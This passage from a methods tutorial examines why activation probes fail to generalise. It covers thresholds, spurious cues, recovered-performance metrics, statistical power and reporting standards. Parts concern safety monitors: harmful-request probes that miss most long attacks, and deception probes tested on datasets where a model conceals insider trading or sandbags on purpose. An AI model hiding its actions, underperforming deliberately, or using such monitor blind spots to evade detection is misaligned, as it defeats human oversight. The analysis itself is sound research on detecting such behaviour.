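As a compromise, the rolling-window probe computes a weighted average over every ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average, so distant code cannot dilute a request and a single odd token usually has less influence. Kramár and colleagues selected this probe for further experiments. Training the attention probe on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

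The thresholds come from validation data without long inputs, so the results in the table depend on both the probe and its threshold. The linear probe rarely flags long inputs, whether harmful or not. The AUROC on long inputs would show whether the probe still ranks attacks above harmless code. If it does, a separate threshold for long inputs could catch some of the attacks it now misses.

A combined error rate can hide a probe's failure on long attacks. Kramár and colleagues weight false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. The attention probe misses 88% of the long attacks and the rolling-window probe misses 3%, but their weighted error rates differ by less than one percentage point (3.53% and 2.64%).

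## Interpreting a drop in performance

Suppose a probe is right on 95% of familiar examples but only 60% of new ones. The drop has at least six possible explanations, and a different check would support each one.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The layer does not encode the property for the new data | Train a new probe on part of the new data | The new probe fails too, even with more examples or a hidden layer |
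| The layer encodes it along another direction | Train a new probe, and test the old one on familiar data with suspected cues matched | Both probes succeed |
| The old probe relies on a correlated cue | Change the cue and keep the label | The scores follow the cue |
| The threshold moved | Compute AUROC, or refit only the threshold | AUROC is still high, or accuracy recovers |
| The labels changed meaning | Relabel samples of both datasets by one rule | The drop shrinks |
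| The test set is too small | Compute a confidence interval for the drop | The interval includes zero |

Several of these can be true at once, so finding one cause doesn't rule out the others.

### Training a probe on the new data

*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) applied the first check to Pi0, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. After training on a series of tasks, Pi0 could still do the earlier ones in the original scenes, but mostly failed when the lighting, camera angle or layout changed.

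To find out why, Ruiz and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the positions of the gripper and the object it handled. They tested a probe trained in the original scenes on both the original and the changed scenes, and compared it with a probe trained and tested in the changed scenes. The original probe tested in the changed scenes performed worst of the three in 96.6% of comparisons for the gripper and 92.9% for the object. The probe trained in the changed scenes recovered part of the lost performance, so they conclude that the information remains but is misaligned with the old probe.

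The transferred probe's median R² for the object was −1.32 in one part of the model and −3.33 in another. A constant offset in the predictions could produce such values without a new direction. If every prediction were off by the same 1.5 standard deviations, R² would be 1 − 1.5² = −1.25, although the probe would still follow the object's movements perfectly. Refitting only the probe's constant would distinguish an offset from a new direction.

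Stacey and colleagues also found that linear probes for correct answers could still do well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. A probe retrained this way needs the same controls as the original, because it can memorise labels or learn a different cue.

### Why equally good probes disagree

Suppose a representation has two features, x₁ for the truth of a statement and x₂ for a cue such as its wording. Each is 1 or −1, and in the training data they are always equal. A linear probe computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and classifies the statement as true if the result is positive. If w₁ + w₂ = 1, every true training statement scores 1 and every false one −1. All such probes therefore have the same accuracy, AUROC and cross-entropy on data like the training data. The table gives these probes' scores for a true statement.

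| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Cue agrees, as in training | Cue absent (x₂ = 0) | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With the cue reversed, the first two probes are always right and the last two always wrong.

The size of the features can affect which probe is learned, because researchers usually penalise large weights. If the cue takes the values 2 and −2 instead, the smallest weights that still give scores of 1 and −1 in training are 0.2 for truth and 0.4 for the cue. A true statement with the cue reversed then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The probe relies mainly on the cue because the cue is larger, even though truth is encoded just as reliably.

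Real representations have thousands of features, which allows far more such disagreement. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a forum post about contrast-consistent search, reports many orthogonal linear probes that all have low loss and high accuracy.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that when probes fail to transfer, researchers have been too quick to conclude that the model has no general representation of truth. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statements, including definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on one kind worked on the others, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them.

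One direction can therefore work in every domain, but this does not show that the domains share a single notion of truth. If one feature marks truth in factual statements and another marks it in sycophantic answers, a probe that adds the two can work on both. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility.

They also measured how similar two probes are. With w_A and w_B for the probes' weights and Σ for the covariance of the test data,

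similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

The similarity between two probes here is the correlation between their scores on the test data. In the two-feature example, the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 1 when the features always agree and −1 when they always disagree. The ordinary cosine between their weights is 0 in both cases.

The similarity between a transferred probe and one trained on the test domain predicted the transferred probe's AUROC almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). This is partly expected because the scores of a good probe trained on the test domain nearly match the labels. The measure cannot predict transfer to unlabelled data, because training the test-domain probe requires labels.

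### Moved thresholds and changed labels

When a probe's scores all shift, its accuracy can fall while its AUROC stays the same, as in the earlier example of five solutions to mathematics problems. A researcher can then refit the threshold on a small labelled sample and test the probe on the rest. This helps with a single new source, but it is not enough when the same threshold must be used for many sources whose scores are not comparable, as with the MLP that David and colleagues tested on held-out datasets.

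An AUROC well below 0.5 suggests that a cue or the labels have reversed. One of Ying and colleagues' datasets asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements count as lies. A probe trained on it had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary kinds of statements. Reversing its scores would give about 0.72, so it distinguishes true from false statements to some extent.

Smaller changes in the labels are harder to notice. Stacey and colleagues tested the same probes under several rules for deciding whether a short answer is correct. On a new task, the probes scored 47% as high as on familiar data when an answer had to match the reference exactly, but 71% as high when a language model judged it.

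For some properties, researchers have no reliable rule for relabelling. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Without such examples, a deception probe's poor transfer may be partly due to incorrect labels.

### A deception probe restricted to a few components

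Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for directions that an ordinary probe had missed. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B with 231 role-playing responses, 172 of them deceptive. They then tested them on three other datasets:

- Insider Trading Report: the model, acting as a trader, decides whether to admit that it used insider information.
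- Insider Trading Confirm: after hiding its use of insider information, the model has to confirm that it used none.
- Sandbagging: the model has instructions to do badly on some tasks on purpose.

They described each representation by its first 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-playing data vary most. They then searched for a small set of components that transfers, repeatedly adding the one that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples. They still fitted the probe's weights to the role-playing data. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. The table gives AUROCs for the two datasets on which the original probe did worst.

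| Training data and components | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, full representation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-playing, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target data, first 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Missing information is an unlikely explanation for the drop, since the last row shows that a linear probe can detect deception in both datasets from the first 100 components. Even weights learned from role-playing nearly match that probe's performance when they use the right components. On Insider Trading Confirm, the original probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

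The search with target labels may make the datasets seem to share more than they do. Even if the role-playing weights were random, about half of them would have the right sign for the target data by chance, and the search could pick those. Repeating the search with shuffled role-playing labels would measure this effect, but Yoo and Skapars don't report doing this.

The second row avoids the problem because it uses no target labels. For each component, a language model compared the role-playing examples at the component's two extremes, described the difference, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that difference would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6. A probe trained on the 19 components that scored 6 in two separate runs closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the target-label search on Insider Trading Report, and 25% on Sandbagging. A probe trained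 on the 19 components with the most variance did much worse.

The Sandbagging gain of 0.056 is uncertain because each of the two AUROCs being compared has a 95% margin of error between 0.04 and 0.05, by a standard approximation. Testing the difference directly on the shared examples could show whether the gain is more than noise.

The descriptions give some idea of what the original probe missed. One component that the search selected for two datasets contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. By comparison, one of the five most influential components in a role-playing probe contrasts denial with admission, but the language model described it as mostly reflecting surface cues such as an explicit "No".

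The influential components also tend to vary more. Ten of the 15 most influential are numbered 12 or lower, compared with two of the 13 that the search chose for Insider Trading Report. This fits the two-feature example, in which the larger feature dominated the probe. But the descriptions are a language model's interpretation of a few examples, and Yoo and Skapars did not test them by changing the components inside the model.

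### What a failed test cannot show

Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that failed extrapolation, such as the low accuracy on long arcs, doesn't show that the knowledge is absent from the representation, because infinitely many predictors can approximate the same function and the probe may have found a different one.

They still worry more about false positives, in which a researcher concludes that a representation encodes information that it lacks. Ordinary tests tend to overestimate what representations encode because probes can learn a task even from random word embeddings. Kutluozen and Internò (2026) similarly argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can read out a property from a rich enough set of features even if the features are random. They therefore recommend three further checks, one of which is testing outside the training distribution.

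The priority is reversed for an auditor who wants to certify that a language model does not encode gender stereotypes. In that case a false negative is the dangerous error. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, study such audits and show that a fall in AUROC need not mean a worse probe. Suppose a probe perfectly separates texts that mention gender, but 70% of the texts in a new dataset don't mention it. In 49% of random pairs, neither text has a marker and the ranking is a coin flip. If texts without markers score halfway between the two classes, the best possible AUROC is

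1 − 0.7² / 2 = 0.755

Hai and Li also estimate the smallest share of marked texts that an audit can reliably detect:

α\* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

Here n is the number of texts and s is the distance between the two classes, in standard deviations. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on the error rates the auditor accepts, and add up to 2.49 for a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection. With s = 2, about 25% of the texts need a marker if there are 100 texts, and about 13% if there are 400. If the share is lower, Hai and Li advise auditors to report an audit that finds nothing as "underpowered" rather than call the model "unbiased".

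### Recovered performance

Recovered performance makes drops comparable across datasets of different difficulty. It extends the share recovered from the easy-to-hard studies to any baseline and any target data:

recovered performance = (transfer − baseline) / (target-trained − baseline)

If the baseline scores 0.60, the transferred probe 0.75 and a probe trained on the target data 0.80, the transferred probe achieves 0.15 / 0.20 = 75% of the target-trained probe's gain over the baseline. For Yoo and Skapars' second row, this percentage is 76% on Insider Trading Report and 21% on Sandbagging. These values are slightly lower than 78% and 25% because the reference is now the target-trained probe.

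*How well do truth probes generalise?* divides one accuracy by another without subtracting a baseline. For each dataset, it takes the best probe trained on that dataset, across eight training methods and ten layers, and uses that probe's accuracy as a threshold. Recovered accuracy is the transferred probe's accuracy divided by this threshold, capped at 100%. In the example, recovered accuracy would be 0.75 / 0.80 = 94%, and a probe no better than the baseline would get 75% instead of zero.

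The post describes about 1,500 probes trained on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. In the middle and late layers, 36% of them recovered more than 80% of the threshold accuracy, and the best averaged 92.8%. But if a dataset has two equally common answers and a threshold of 90%, a probe that recovers 80% of the threshold is 72% accurate, so it recovers only 55% of the threshold's margin over guessing.

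A reader of the post asked whether the metric favours ineffective probes. The author replied that a random probe would do poorly next to the best probe on each dataset. That is true when the threshold is close to 100%, but when the threshold is 62.5%, guessing between two answers recovers 80% of it. The metric also can't detect a shift in the cut-off between "true" and "false", because on most datasets it only checks whether the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect ones, and on two others it uses the best available cut-off.

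The baseline must be suitable because the amount of performance recovered depends on it. In the example, raising the baseline from 0.60 to 0.70 lowers recovered performance from 75% to 50%. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* recommends comparing probes with random probes, which scored above 50% in its experiments.

### How many examples a comparison needs

Recovered performance can be very imprecise. With 400 test examples, an accuracy of 0.75 has a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points. Even if the other two scores are exact, recovered performance could then be anywhere from 54% to 96%.

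To compare two probes on the same examples, researchers can use McNemar's test, which considers only the examples that exactly one probe gets right. If the first probe alone is right on b examples and the second alone on c,

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that on a hard set of 100 examples, the probe trained on all data is alone in being right on ten and the extrapolation probe on five. The gap is five points, but χ² is only 1.7. With 400 examples and the same proportions, χ² is 6.7.

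Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used this test in *On the data requirements of probing* to study how many examples a comparison needs. They aimed for a power of at least 0.8, meaning the test detects a real difference at least 80% of the time. When they compared how well BERT and GloVe encode verb tense, accuracies usually differed by three to five points, and 1,024 test sentences were too few but 4,096 were enough. When they compared BERT with a copy damaged by training on scrambled text, the difference was 9 to 15 points and 256 sentences were enough.

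They also propose a way to choose the size of the training set from a small pilot study. For a linear probe on BERT and a pilot difference of Δ, their formula works out at about

N = 384 / Δ²

A difference of five points would require about 154,000 training examples, and half that difference would require four times as many. The recommendations are unstable because small pilots measure Δ poorly. For BERT and GloVe, the recommendations ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million examples. If the two probes are equally good, the formula still gives a figure in the millions, so Zhu and colleagues advise repeating the pilot to check whether there is a difference.

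The formula also contains a counting error. It uses 2³² × 769 as the number of possible probes, but if each of the 769 weights can take 2³² values, there are (2³²)⁷⁶⁹. Correcting this would make the recommended amount of data more than 350 times as large. The paper's own comparisons needed far less data than even the uncorrected formula gives, so estimating power by simulation is the more useful part of the method.

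Measuring selectivity takes more data than measuring accuracy because selectivity combines the errors of two scores. Zhu and colleagues' bound on the error doubles, so keeping the same precision takes four times as many examples. McNemar's test requires both scores to come from the same test examples, so it can't compare accuracy on seen and unseen words. For that comparison, researchers need a confidence interval for the difference between two separate groups.

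### Reading the scores together

In the following table, the seen/unseen gap is Rosa and colleagues' measure of memorisation. The extrapolation gap is the accuracy of the hard-set control run minus the accuracy of the probe trained on easy data. The readings assume that the control task assigns its random labels to the units the probe might memorise.

| Accuracy on familiar data | Selectivity | Seen/unseen gap | Extrapolation gap | Likely reading |
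|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Near zero | Small, both probes do well | The probe uses something that carries over to new words and hard examples, possibly a cue that also carries over |
| High | High | Near zero | Large | The probe uses a shortcut that works for new words, or the hard examples need another direction |
| High | Low | Large | Small or large | The probe memorises many of its labels |
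| High | Low | Near zero | Small, both probes do well | The probe could memorise but seems not to, at least for rare words |
| High | High | Near zero | Small, both probes do badly | The hard set is too difficult or badly labelled, so the test is inconclusive |
| Low | Low | Near zero | Small, both probes do badly | This kind of probe cannot find the property, or has too little data |

None of these scores shows that the network uses the property.

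### What to report

A study that claims a probe does or does not generalise should state:

- the claim, the type of probe, the layer, and the data used to choose them
- the evaluation score, a baseline, and the number of examples in each class and group
- the accuracies on the real and control tasks, and which units received random labels
- which words or groups were absent from training, with separate scores for seen and unseen ones
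- the hardness score and split points, or what distinguishes the new dataset
- the result of a probe trained on the full or target data and tested on the same examples
- how the threshold was set, and whether the same labelling rule applies to both datasets
- confidence intervals and the variation between random seeds
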